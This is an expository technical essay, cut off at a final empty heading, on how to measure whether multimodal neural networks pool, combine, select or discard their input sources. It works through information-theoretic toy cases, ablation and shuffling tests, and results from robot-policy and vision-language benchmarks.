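# Measuring whether neural networks pool, combine or discard multiple input sources

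## What a network can do with two sources

Many neural networks receive several inputs at once. A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text, and a robot policy takes camera frames and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Each input is a *source*, and the quantity the network has to predict is the *target*. A network's overall score, such as its accuracy on a test set, seldom shows which sources it uses or how it puts them together, because one source is often enough for a good score.

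In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a 97.1% success rate for the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. When they gave the policy a blank instruction, success hardly changed on the object suite, where the robot has to pick up a named item. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) replaced the instruction with gibberish and still saw 97 to 100% success on that suite. When they used a valid instruction that named a different object in view, the policy carried out the scene's usual task in 97 to 100% of episodes and the requested one in 0 to 1%.

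The policy can do without the instruction in LIBERO-Object because each task has its own arrangement of distractor objects, so the layout alone identifies the task. In LIBERO-Goal, one scene supports ten different goals, and there Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT completed the swapped-in task in 97% of episodes. When they trained a single policy on all the suites, the rates were 98% on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object. One set of weights can therefore use a source in some situations and ignore it in others, so Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models of this kind tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong.

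### Four treatments

A network *pools* two sources when it uses overlapping evidence from both, so that the result is more reliable than either alone or remains usable when one is missing, as when averaging two thermometers in the same room. It *combines* them when it uses information unique to each source, or information available only from the two together, as when it takes a street name from one source and the house number from the other. It *discards* a source when that source is present but does not affect its outputs, as OpenVLA-OFT does with the instruction on LIBERO-Object. It *selects* when it follows one source on each example and ignores the other, and the source it follows changes between examples.

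Selecting can look like pooling when only averages are examined. Xie and Alanwar asked six vision-language models to locate a marker on a ruled line, using an image of the line and a sentence that stated an interval for the position. They made the two sources disagree slightly. A model's average answer might lie three tenths of the way from the text's value to the image's value, as it would if the model took a weighted average of the two. But between 39 and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, were the exact midpoint of the stated interval. The models had often copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest.

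Researchers asked questions of this kind about brains before anyone asked them about multimodal networks. Those who study population codes, in which several neurons respond to one stimulus, ask whether single responses carry the information about the stimulus or only their combination does. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, had this problem among others in mind when they proposed splitting information into redundant parts (carried by both sources), unique parts (carried by only one) and synergistic parts (carried only by the pair). Perception researchers have long measured how people weigh one sense against another. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, draw a parallel with strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes. People with strabismus can do as well as others on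 most visual tasks, since either eye suffices, but their neurons may each come to process signals from only one eye. In machine learning, the same worry arose over visual question answering, where models often relied on the text of the question and ignored the picture.

### How much a source offers

Whether a network could gain anything from a source depends on how much the source reveals about the target. Information theory measures this in bits. It starts from the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at a source, the entropy of Y:

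$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.722 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The *mutual information* between A and Y is the average reduction in this uncertainty that comes from learning A:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A)$$

It is zero exactly when A and Y are independent. *Conditional mutual information* measures the further reduction that B brings to someone who already knows A:

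$$I(B;Y\mid A) = H(Y\mid A) - H(Y\mid A,B)$$

Adding the two equations gives the total information that the two sources provide about $Y$, $I(A,B;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y\mid A)$. The conditional term $I(B;Y\mid A)$ can be smaller or larger than $I(B;Y)$. It can be zero even when $B$ is very informative alone, and it can equal the whole total even when $B$ alone carries no information about $Y$.

The conditional information that the instruction adds to the image is low in one LIBERO suite and high in another. In the object suite, the instruction is highly informative by itself because it names the target, but it adds nothing to the image because the layout already identifies the task. Xie and Alanwar cite earlier work in which Lian and colleagues attribute policies' failure to use language to this vanishing conditional information. In LIBERO-Goal, the scene leaves ten goals open. If they are equally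 frequent, the instruction adds $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits to the information in the image.

### Four source pairs with known answers

The exact information values of four toy pairs can be worked out by hand, but real images and sentences are too complicated for this.

With *exact copies*, Y is a fair bit and A and B both equal Y. Each source alone supplies 1 bit about Y, and the two together also supply 1 bit.

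In the *separate parts* case, A and B are independent fair bits and Y is the pair (A, B). Y has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, one from each source.

With *exclusive-or*, A and B are again independent fair bits, but Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Learning that A is 1 leaves Y at even odds, because B is as likely to be 0 as 1. Each source alone supplies 0 bits about Y, and the pair supplies 1. Williams and Beer use exclusive-or as their example of synergy and exact copies as their example of redundancy. Kleinman and colleagues mention a natural relative of exclusive-or, the random-dot stereogram, which consists of two patterns of dots, one for each eye, that together contain a figure neither shows alone.

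With *noisy copies*, Y is a fair bit and each source agrees with it 80% of the time, with independent errors. This pair takes a little more arithmetic. Start with A alone. Whatever value A has, Y equals it with probability 0.8, so the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(Y\mid A) = -(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) = 0.7219$$

and $I(A;Y) = 1 - 0.7219 = 0.278$ bits. By symmetry B supplies the same amount.

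With both sources in hand there are two situations to keep apart. The sources agree if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which makes 0.68 in all. In that case the value they agree on is correct with probability 0.64/0.68 = 0.941, and the uncertainty left over is 0.3228 bits. The sources disagree with probability 0.32. Then either one is as likely to be right as the other, and the full 1 bit remains. Weighting the two situations by their probabilities gives

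$$H(Y\mid A,B) = 0.68 \times 0.3228 + 0.32 \times 1 = 0.5395$$

so $I(A,B;Y) = 1 - 0.5395 = 0.4605$, or 0.461 bits. That is less than the sum of 0.278 and 0.278, because the evidence overlaps, and more than either alone. Knowing A, one gains another 0.182 bits from B.

| Source pair | $I(A;Y)$ | $I(B;Y)$ | $I(A,B;Y)$ | $I(B;Y\mid A)$ | Best accuracy from A | Best accuracy from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
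| Exact copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Separate parts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Noisy copies | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.461 | 0.182 | 80% | 80% |

The last row has an odd feature. B adds information, yet the best possible accuracy does not move. A guesser with both sources follows them when they agree, which is right in 64% of all cases, and tosses a coin when they disagree, which is right in another 16%. That makes 80%, the same as following A and never looking at B. What the guesser gains is knowledge of when to be confident: 94% sure in about two thirds of cases, and at even odds in the rest. A score that rewards accurate probabilities would register the difference. Plain accuracy cannot, so it would not separate a network that pools noisy copies from one that discards B. (A third noisy copy would help, since a majority vote among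 three is right 89.6% of the time.)

### Data, layer and output

All these figures are properties of the data, not of a network. Suppose A and B are exact copies that both equal the target Y, and consider three networks. The copier outputs A, the averager outputs the mean of A and B, and the switcher outputs A on some examples and B on others. All three give the same correct output on every input that occurs, yet the copier discards B, the averager pools the sources and the switcher selects between them. Discarding B does not reduce the copier's accuracy, because $I(B;Y\mid A)$ is zero. The networks' outputs can differ only on inputs that never occur in the data. For example, given A = 1 and B = 0, the averager outputs 0.5 and the copier outputs 1.

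Something close to this happens in real training. Xie and Alanwar painted a colored square in the corner of every LIBERO-Goal training frame, one color per task, so that the square and the instruction each identified the task completely. After training, they showed the policy the square for one task and the instruction for another. It carried out the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares, so it had discarded the square. They attribute this to the base model's existing pathway for instructions, which fit the data before the square could matter. The two cues have equal information values, so those values could not have predicted which cue the policy would use.

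Networks can also treat the same data differently. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97 to 100% with gibberish instructions, but Xie and Alanwar found that unreadable instructions cut another policy, π0.5, to between 62 and 72%. The two policies differ in both pretraining and training recipe, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

Three separate questions each need their own kind of evidence: what information the sources contain about the target, what information a layer of the network contains, and what the output depends on.

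People often mistake evidence about the data for evidence about a network. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. This shows that the text is often enough to answer the questions, but not whether the models use images when they have them. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because that model has no image input, its success is evidence only about the questions.

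Benchmarks differ widely in how many of their questions can be answered from the text alone. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 46.1% of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This count is generous, because five models have five chances to guess correctly. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 0.012, on a medical benchmark, and 0.773, on a document benchmark. Such a gain in accuracy is not an estimate of conditional mutual information. For the noisy copies, the gain in accuracy is zero, but the gain in information is 0.182 bits.

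A good score is stronger evidence that a network uses both sources when the text alone is not enough to answer the question. On exclusive-or, for example, no network beats 50% without using both. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) comes close to this with real pictures. On its newly written questions, open models' accuracy falls to almost nothing without the image, so their accuracy with the image comes from using it.

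To learn what information a layer contains, researchers train a *probe*. They freeze the network, record the layer's activations (the numbers it computes) on many examples, and fit a small model, usually a linear one, to predict some quantity from them. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the quantity can be recovered from that layer, but training may not have put it there. Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026), in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, studied a network with one branch for a recording's waveform and another for its spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. They scored probes by the probability of ranking an abnormal recording above a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the trained spectrogram branch scored 0.7995, barely more than the 0.7903 from a probe on an untrained copy of the branch. A failed linear probe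 is also weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be present in a form that a linear model cannot extract.

To learn what a network's output depends on, one has to change something and see how the output responds. *Ablation* does this by removing or replacing an input or an internal component. When Khan and colleagues set the spectrogram to zero, the network's overall score of about 0.94 changed by only 0.0008. The spectrogram branch trained alone reached 0.936, so the spectrogram was informative but the joint network made almost no use of it. However, individual predictions could have moved in opposite directions and left the average unchanged, and the network was never trained on an all-zero spectrogram.

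A network's activations can encode information that its output does not follow. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name another object in the same LIBERO-Object scene. Probes on π0.5 and a second policy, GR00T N1.7, recovered the newly named object almost perfectly, but the robots still went for the old object in 86.5% and 96.5% of trials, respectively. The probes' success is less surprising than it sounds because they read the activations at the instruction's own words. It also does not show how much of that information reached the part of the network that moves the arm.

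Even so, the policies do not discard the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, success on the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for π0.5 and from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T N1.7. The movements depend on the instruction, although the choice of object mostly does not. A claim that an output depends on a source is therefore incomplete without stating which aspect of the output is meant and how the source was changed.

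## Removing a source and measuring what is lost

The most direct test of whether a network uses a source is to remove that source and score the network again. But unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the network ignores the source, as the example of exact copies illustrates. Suppose the bits are coded as +1 and −1, and the averager outputs the sign of A + B, with a coin toss when the sum is zero. If B is set to zero, the sum is just A, its sign is still right, and accuracy stays at 1.0. The copier also stays at 1.0, so removing B doesn't distinguish a network that pools the sources from one that discards B.

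Removing A distinguishes the averager from the copier. The averager still receives B and still scores 1.0, while the copier receives only a zero and drops to 0.5.

### Four cells

The full procedure keeps the trained weights fixed and scores the network four times on the same examples: with both sources, with A only, with B only and with neither. The other scores are hard to interpret without the last one. A network that scores 1.0 with A only and with B only may be pooling the sources, or it may be getting the answer from somewhere else, such as a target that hardly varies or a label that leaks through a third input. In the second case, it will still score 1.0 with both sources removed.

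One number summarizes how the four scores relate. Writing $S$ for the score in each cell, the interaction contrast is

$$C = S(A,B) - S(A) - S(B) + S(\varnothing)$$

This is the gain from adding B when A is present, minus the gain from adding B when A is absent. It is negative when either source can stand in for the other and positive when each needs the other. The table gives accuracies for the toy cases when zero replaces a missing source. The switcher follows A on a random half of the examples and B on the rest.

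| Network and data | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averager, exact copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Copier, exact copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Switcher, exact copies | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Separate parts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

The five rows all differ, but the switcher's row depends on how it behaves when its chosen source is missing. If it falls back on whichever source is not zero, its row would be identical to the averager's, and ablation could not distinguish it from a network that pools.

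The "A only" cell is also different from the score of a network trained on A alone. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, classified styles of humor from text, audio and video. A network trained on text alone reached 74.9%. In a network whose three streams attend to one another, the text pathway reached only 56.4% when read out through its own classifier. They conclude that fusion damaged the strongest source, which may be right. But they also expect the weaker streams in their own design to score worse alone, because training no longer tunes those streams for standalone classification, and the same could be true of the text pathway here. In either case, 74.9% is the better guide to how useful the text is, because 56.4% describes only one pathway in one trained network.

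### What to put in the source's place

Most networks need some value where the missing source was, and the choice can change the result. Zero worked neatly above only because it lies halfway between +1 and −1. Code the same bits as 0 and 1, let the averager output 1 when the mean of its inputs exceeds one half, and zero becomes a claim that the bit is 0. When A is 1 the mean is now exactly one half and the averager tosses a coin, so accuracy with B "removed" is 0.75 instead of 1.0. Nothing about the network's use of its sources has changed. (An all-zero spectrogram, as in the heart-sound test, is open to the same doubt.)

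Replacing B with its mean avoids this problem, since the mean is the halfway point under either coding. With real data such as photographs, though, the mean of ten thousand images is a grey blur unlike any input the network was trained on.

Shuffling takes B from another randomly chosen example. Every value the network receives is then a real one, but the pairs may not be. For exact copies coded as ±1, the borrowed B agrees with A half the time, and the averager is right. In the other half the two cancel, and it tosses a coin. Its accuracy is

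$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

where zeroing gave 1.0. Zeroing measures whether the averager can manage without B, while shuffling also measures how far a false B misleads it. The two results are more useful together. The averager scores 1.0 and 0.75, the copier 1.0 and 1.0, and the random switcher 0.75 and 0.75.

*SHAPE* (2022) raises a related objection to shuffling. Shuffling B creates a new dataset in which B is independent of both A and the target, and it mixes replacements from the same class with replacements from other classes. The two kinds of replacement can move the score in opposite directions and cancel out. They do not cancel out for the averager, but its score of 0.75 is still an average of 1.0 for same-class replacements and 0.5 for the others, and the two scores are worth reporting separately.

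One could instead draw B from its distribution given A, which keeps the pairs realistic. If the two sources are exact copies, the draw always equals A, so no network loses anything. Even the copier, which reads only A, keeps its 1.0 when A is replaced by a draw given B. Conditional sampling thus measures whether the network gains from what one source adds to the other, not whether the output depends on the source. It also requires a model that can produce plausible images for a given question, and that model's errors affect the result.

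Transformers take their inputs as a sequence of tokens (vectors that each stand for a piece of text or a patch of an image), so an experimenter can also remove an image by deleting its tokens without replacing them. This avoids giving the network false values, but its training may not have included any sequences without image tokens.

The method of removing a source matters for large models too. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" option to questions about pictures. When they blended the images with 75% random noise, Gemma-12B chose "unknown" 78% of the time and Qwen3-32B 81%. With no image, both chose it 0% of the time. If noise and absence both count as removing the image, the two tests lead to opposite conclusions about whether these models detect that the evidence is gone.

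### Accuracy or bits

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of replacement. For the noisy copies, accuracy is 80% with or without B, but *log loss* differs. Log loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer, and lower is better.

A network can combine the two noisy copies optimally by counting each source as odds of 4 to 1 for the value it shows and multiplying the odds. Its log loss with both sources is then 0.540 bits. If B is set to zero (in the ±1 coding), the network always assigns probability 0.8 to the value A shows, and its log loss rises to 0.722 bits. The increase of 0.182 bits equals the conditional information $I(B;Y\mid A)$ worked out earlier. A network that reads only A has a log loss of 0.722 bits with or without B, so the change in log loss distinguishes a network that pools the sources from one that discards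 B.

Shuffling B gives a much larger figure on the same network. A B value taken from another example agrees with A half the time by chance, and the network then assigns a probability of 0.941 to an answer that is right only 80% of the time. Its log loss rises by 0.404 bits to 0.944, and its accuracy falls to 0.65. The rise in log loss is more than twice B's actual contribution because most of it comes from overconfidence.

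The choice of metric can also change the sign of the contrast or make it zero. With separate parts, each source independently determines half of the answer. The contrast in accuracy is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = +0.25, which makes the sources look interdependent. In bits, the network gains 2 from both sources, 1 from either alone and 0 from neither, so the contrast is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The two metrics differ because the answer is right only if both parts are right, so the probabilities of getting each part right multiply, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A positive contrast in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has found information that only the two sources together provide. Reporting both metrics is better wherever the network gives probabilities.

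### Scores built from the cells

Several published scores compress these cells into one number per source. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, defined the *conditional utilization rate* for networks with one branch per source. Fusion modules at several layers summarize both branches and use the summaries to rescale each branch's activations. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the network averages the two. To cut the A branch off from B, they replace B's summary in every module with its average over the training set. The rate for B is the relative loss of accuracy that follows:

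$$u(B\mid A) = \frac{\text{Acc}(A\text{ branch, connected}) - \text{Acc}(A\text{ branch, cut off})}{\text{Acc}(A\text{ branch, connected})}$$

On a hand-gesture task with color video and depth video, the rate for depth given color was 0.63, and the rate for color given depth was 0.01. Together, these rates support Wu and colleagues' interpretation that the network relies on depth and almost ignores color. The color branch lost 63% of its accuracy when cut off from depth, so it had learned little from the color video itself. The 0.01 alone would also be consistent with pooling, since a depth branch that has learned the task can do without color.

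They also ran a close equivalent of the exact copies test on real data by training networks on two identical inputs. They trained 80 networks on digit images, 27 on views of 3D objects and 60 on gestures, with different learning rates and random starting weights. Many of these networks still relied heavily on one copy, but which copy varied from run to run. The difference between the two rates therefore averaged about zero across runs, which would have wrongly suggested that those networks used both copies equally.

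Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, adapted the rate to networks that join their sources once and predict from the result. Each source's encoder gets a small prediction head of its own, and the rate for A becomes the joint accuracy minus the accuracy of B's head, divided by the joint accuracy. On CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express six emotions, the joint network scored 62.6%, its audio head 58.2% and its video head 26.6%. That gives

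$$u_{\text{audio}} = \frac{62.6 - 26.6}{62.6} = 0.58, \qquad u_{\text{video}} = \frac{62.6 - 58.2}{62.6} = 0.07$$

A network trained on the video alone reached 60.7% accuracy, so the joint network's encoder had missed much of the useful information in the video. Slowing learning for whichever source was ahead raised the video head's accuracy to 60.8% and the joint accuracy to 75.1%, and made the two rates almost equal, at 0.19 and 0.20.

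The revised rate takes little enough compute to calculate after every pass through the training data, but it now compares the scores of three heads and no longer removes anything from the joint prediction. If both encoders carry exact copies of the same information and all three heads score 100%, both rates are zero whether the joint head averages the two encodings or reads one and discards the other.

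*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) defines a measure that works on any classifier. A source's perceptual score is the accuracy on intact examples minus the accuracy after shuffling that source across the test set, averaged over five shuffles. LXMERT, an early vision-language network, had an accuracy of 68.97% on a standard set of questions about photographs. Its accuracy fell to 36.46% with shuffled images and 27.41% with shuffled questions.

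Gat and colleagues then normalize the drop in accuracy in one of two ways. They divide it by the gap between a majority-vote guesser's accuracy and 100% to compare tasks, or by the network's own accuracy to compare networks. On yes/no questions, shuffling the images lowered LXMERT's accuracy by 20.72 points, which is 41% under the task normalization and 24% under the model normalization. Perceptual scores should therefore be reported with the raw accuracies.

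Gat and colleagues' most striking case is CSS, a method that creates extra training examples by masking objects in pictures or words in questions. On a dataset whose typical answers differ between training and test, CSS had the best overall accuracy of the three methods they compared. Shuffling the images lowered its accuracy on yes/no questions only from 83.11% to 82.52%. Gat and colleagues suspected that the extra examples had mainly changed how often each answer appeared in training, so they retrained an older method with the altered answers but the original images and questions. It reached 57.54% overall accuracy, compared with 57.89% for CSS.

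A drop this small under shuffling is better evidence of discarding than the same drop under zeroing, because a false image should mislead a network that pools. With more than two sources this becomes less clear. In a visual-dialog task, Gat and colleagues found that shuffling the image captions left one network's ranking score at exactly 69.00, and they suggest that the captions are redundant. The network may have discarded the captions, or the image, the question and the earlier dialog may have outvoted a false one. (With three exact copies, a majority vote shrugs off one shuffled copy and stays at 1.0.)

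Perceptual scores also do not add up to a fixed total. Gat and colleagues built synthetic data in which the label depends on whether two hidden factors, one behind each source, have the same sign, a continuous version of exclusive-or. A small nonlinear network reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling one source lowered accuracy by 49.85 points and shuffling the other lowered it by 50.10, so each source gets credit for the network's whole gain over chance, which was only about 50 points.

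*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of how to split the proceeds of a joint venture, repair the bookkeeping. They add the sources in every possible order and average each source's contribution. With two sources there are only two orders:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[S(A) - S(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[S(A,B) - S(B)\big]$$

The values for A and B now sum to the total gain over the empty cell, but averaging over orders loses information that the four cells contain. For the averager on exact copies, with zeroing, A adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so $\phi_A = 0.25$. For exclusive-or, A adds 0 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so $\phi_A$ is again 0.25. B also gets 0.25 in both cases. The averager works with either source alone and the exclusive-or network needs both, yet their Shapley values are identical. The random switcher has the same values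 too. The interaction contrast distinguishes the three networks, at −0.5 for the averager, +0.5 for exclusive-or and 0 for the random switcher.

*MM-SHAP* (2022) applies Shapley values to a vision-language model's output instead of its accuracy, so the method can be used on a model that fails the task. It reports a text share and an image share that add up to 100%. On tests that pair pictures with true and false captions, a version of ALBEF fine-tuned to answer questions had an average text share of 62.4%, and a version fine-tuned to locate objects from descriptions had 56.0%. The fine-tuning evidently shifted the balance, but neither figure shows whether the two sources overlapped or depended on each other. Because the shares must add up to 100%, they also don't show how strongly the output responded to the inputs.

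### Vision-language models without their images

Most of the recent evidence about large models comes from removing one source, the image. Asadi and colleagues define a *mirage-score* as accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it. The four commercial models they tested averaged 70 to 80%. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

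The ratio has no correction for guessing. A model that gets 90% of yes/no questions right with the image and tosses a coin without it has a mirage-score of 56%, although everything it achieved above chance came from the image. So their finding that accuracy without images always exceeded the extra accuracy from images is less dramatic than it sounds, at least for benchmarks with few answer options. (Values near 99% are a different matter, as no guessing floor explains those.)

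Their experiment also shows that accuracy without the image can depend on whether the prompt says the image is missing. In most runs they left the image out without saying so, and the models often described a picture that did not exist and reasoned from it. When they told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, accuracy fell markedly, even though the inputs held the same information about the right answer. Accuracy without the image therefore depends partly on how willing a model is to answer, and an evaluator who reports it should give the exact wording of the prompt.

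*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* found nearly the opposite pattern. Its 540 images come from 21 existing benchmarks, and each appears with its original question and four new ones. Without the image, six smaller open models scored between 1 and 9% across the new questions. On the original questions they scored 5 to 9% without the image and 40 to 69% with it. The low scores without the image suggest that few of the questions can be guessed from a short list of options. This may explain much of the contrast with the mirage-scores, and so may the use of weaker models. The paper concludes that text alone is not enough to answer these questions, but it shows this only for the six smaller models. The commercial models, which know more about the world, were not tested without images.

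Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, come closest to filling all four cells for a real model. They wrote 2,366 questions about pictures connected with Polish culture and language, and tested models with the full input, with only the question removed, and with only the image removed. Random guessing is the floor. The table shows the results, in percent, for their best model, Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode. The contrasts are calculated from their figures.

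| Question type | Full input | No question | No image | Random guesser | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.94 | 55.99 | 29.08 | 0.38 | −18.75 |
| Yes/no | 83.89 | 51.54 | 54.20 | 50.00 | +28.15 |
| Open answer | 64.51 | 0.00 | 12.11 | 0.00 | +52.40 |
| Average | 71.45 | 35.84 | 31.80 | 16.79 | +20.60 |

On average, the model seems to need the image and the question together, which is unsurprising because it can't answer a question it hasn't been given. For multiple choice, the contrast changes sign, as if the image and the question were interchangeable. This is probably because the answer options stay in the prompt when the question is removed, and the image and options are often enough to identify the right answer. The options are a third source, present in both of the middle columns, so the baseline should be the model's score on the options alone. Random guessing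 is a poor substitute, especially since Kołos and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model gives it under every rotation of the options, which lowers the random score to 0.38%. If the model scored above about 19% on the options alone, the multiple-choice contrast would be positive too.

Lan and colleagues deleted increasing shares of an image's tokens at random before passing the rest to the language model. They measured accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. With 75% of the tokens gone, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the image tokens missing than with all of them.

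They offer three possible explanations: the tokens repeat one another, a coarse impression of the scene is enough, or the wording of the questions reveals the answer. Their control is strong evidence against wording as the full explanation, because all seven models they tested dropped to near chance without an image. They acknowledge that the tokens repeat one another because the image encoder mixes information between patches before any tokens are deleted, so a surviving token may carry part of what the deleted ones held. But most models also stayed well above chance when large parts of the image itself were blacked out or covered in noise, so mixing inside the encoder cannot account for the whole result.

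Lan and colleagues then altered the object they were asking about, using only pictures that contained it. Blacking out the object's pixels lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of "yes" answers from 96 to 90%, and covering the whole box around it lowered the rate to 74%. The blacked-out pixels still show the object's outline, which may help the model recognize it. A better test was to replace the object with an unrelated one, so that "yes" was always wrong. Six models still said "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases. Lan and colleagues also measured the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". It shrank under all of these changes but often didn't cross zero, so the answer and the accuracy stayed the same even though the evidence for the answer had weakened.

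### What a right answer without the image implies

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, the image wasn't necessary for that question, but the model may still use the image when it has one, as the averager uses B.

Asadi and colleagues write that if a system's outputs do not meaningfully shift when the visual input is removed, the system is by definition not grounding its reasoning in that input. This test is stricter than comparing accuracies because it compares the outputs themselves. But it would still wrongly conclude that the averager does not use B. When B is set to zero on the exact copies, every answer stays the same. Only the size of the sum changes, from 2 to 1, much as the gap between "yes" and "no" shrank in Lan and colleagues' models. Replacing B with a false value would have exposed the dependence.

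Failing without the image also doesn't prove that a model was reading the relevant part of it, as the replaced objects show. The model may also have declined to answer. Without the image, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.35% on Kołos and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and GPT-5.4 scored 23.95%, although their scores with the image were within about a point of each other. Refusals are one possible reason for the gap, and accuracy scores alone cannot rule them out.

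Average accuracy can also hide how much a model depends on a source. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right with the image and 55% without it. The image may have corrected 15% of the answers and harmed none, or it may have corrected 45% and made 30% wrong. In the second case, the image determines whether the model is right on three quarters of the questions. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by counting the answers that change in each direction, which requires no further testing because they already have both sets of answers.

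## Dividing a network's variation between its sources

A second group of methods measures changes in a network's scores and activations, including changes that leave every answer the same. The experimenter holds source B fixed, feeds the network many values of source A, and records how much an output or a single unit varies. If a unit's activation stays constant across a thousand different images from A, the unit does not depend on A, at least for that value of B.

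This procedure requires only a dataset to draw from and a network to run, not an estimate of the probability distribution over images. A few hundred draws are enough for a usable estimate of one activation's variance, whether the source is a single bit or a photograph with 150,000 pixel values.

### Single units

Kleinman and colleagues define the *source variance* of a unit $f$ due to A as its variance when B stays at some value $b$ and A is drawn from the dataset:

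$$SV(A,b) = \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim p(a)}\big[f(a,b)\big]$$

Swapping the roles gives $SV(B,a)$. The *relative source variance*, or RSV, compares the two:

$$RSV(a,b) = \frac{SV(A,b) - SV(B,a)}{SV(A,b) + SV(B,a)}$$

It is 1 for a unit that responds only to A, −1 for one that responds only to B, and 0 for one that varies equally with both.

If a unit computes $0.8a + 0.2b$ from two inputs with variance 1, fixing $b$ makes the second term constant, so $SV(A,b) = 0.8^2 = 0.64$. Similarly, $SV(B,a) = 0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the RSV is 0.60/0.68 = 0.88. Squaring turns the 4 to 1 ratio of weights into a 16 to 1 ratio of variances, so the weaker source can still contribute meaningfully when the RSV is near 0.9. The RSV also depends on the data, and the same unit would have an RSV of 0 if $b$ had a variance of 16.

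If $a$ and $b$ are bits coded as ±1, a unit that computes $a + b$ and a unit that computes $a \times b$ both have an RSV of 0, because each source variance is 1. For the product, this is because the output flips between +1 and −1 when either bit varies and the other is fixed. The product is exclusive-or in this coding, up to a sign. RSV can therefore be used to detect a unit that discards a source, but not to distinguish a unit that adds two sources from one that responds only to their combination.

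With continuous inputs, the product's RSV for a given pair of values is $(b^2 - a^2)/(b^2 + a^2)$, which depends on which value is larger. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, 29% of pairs give a score beyond ±0.9, and a histogram over pairs has peaks at both ends. Kleinman and colleagues plot histograms that mix units and example pairs, so a layer of multiplying units could look like a layer of units that each follow one source. Averaging each source variance over the fixed values before taking the ratio avoids this and gives the product an RSV of 0.

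There is also a discrepancy between the procedure and the paper's appendix. The procedure draws A from the whole dataset regardless of $b$ (the marginal distribution). The appendix works out a variance conditional on the other source, which means drawing only values that plausibly occur with it. Its example has two views of a common signal, $x_a = x_0 + n_a$ and $x_b = x_0 + n_b$, in which all three components have variance 1, and a unit $z = w x_a + (1-w)x_b$. With $x_a$ fixed, only $x_b$ can move $z$. The variance of $x_b$ is 2 in the whole dataset and 1.5 once $x_a$ is known, so

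$$\text{marginal: } 2(1-w)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } 1.5(1-w)^2$$

The closed form in the appendix is missing a square on a covariance term. At $w = 1$ it gives a variance of 1, but the correct value is 0, because the unit then equals $x_a$ and cannot vary once $x_a$ is fixed.

For linear units and normally distributed sources, conditioning doesn't change the RSV. It multiplies both source variances by the same factor, $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the sources, and the factor cancels in the ratio. For nonlinear units, conditioning does affect the RSV. If the sources are exact copies, the conditional RSV is undefined, because fixing one source also fixes the other and the ratio becomes 0/0.

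### Units after an early deficit

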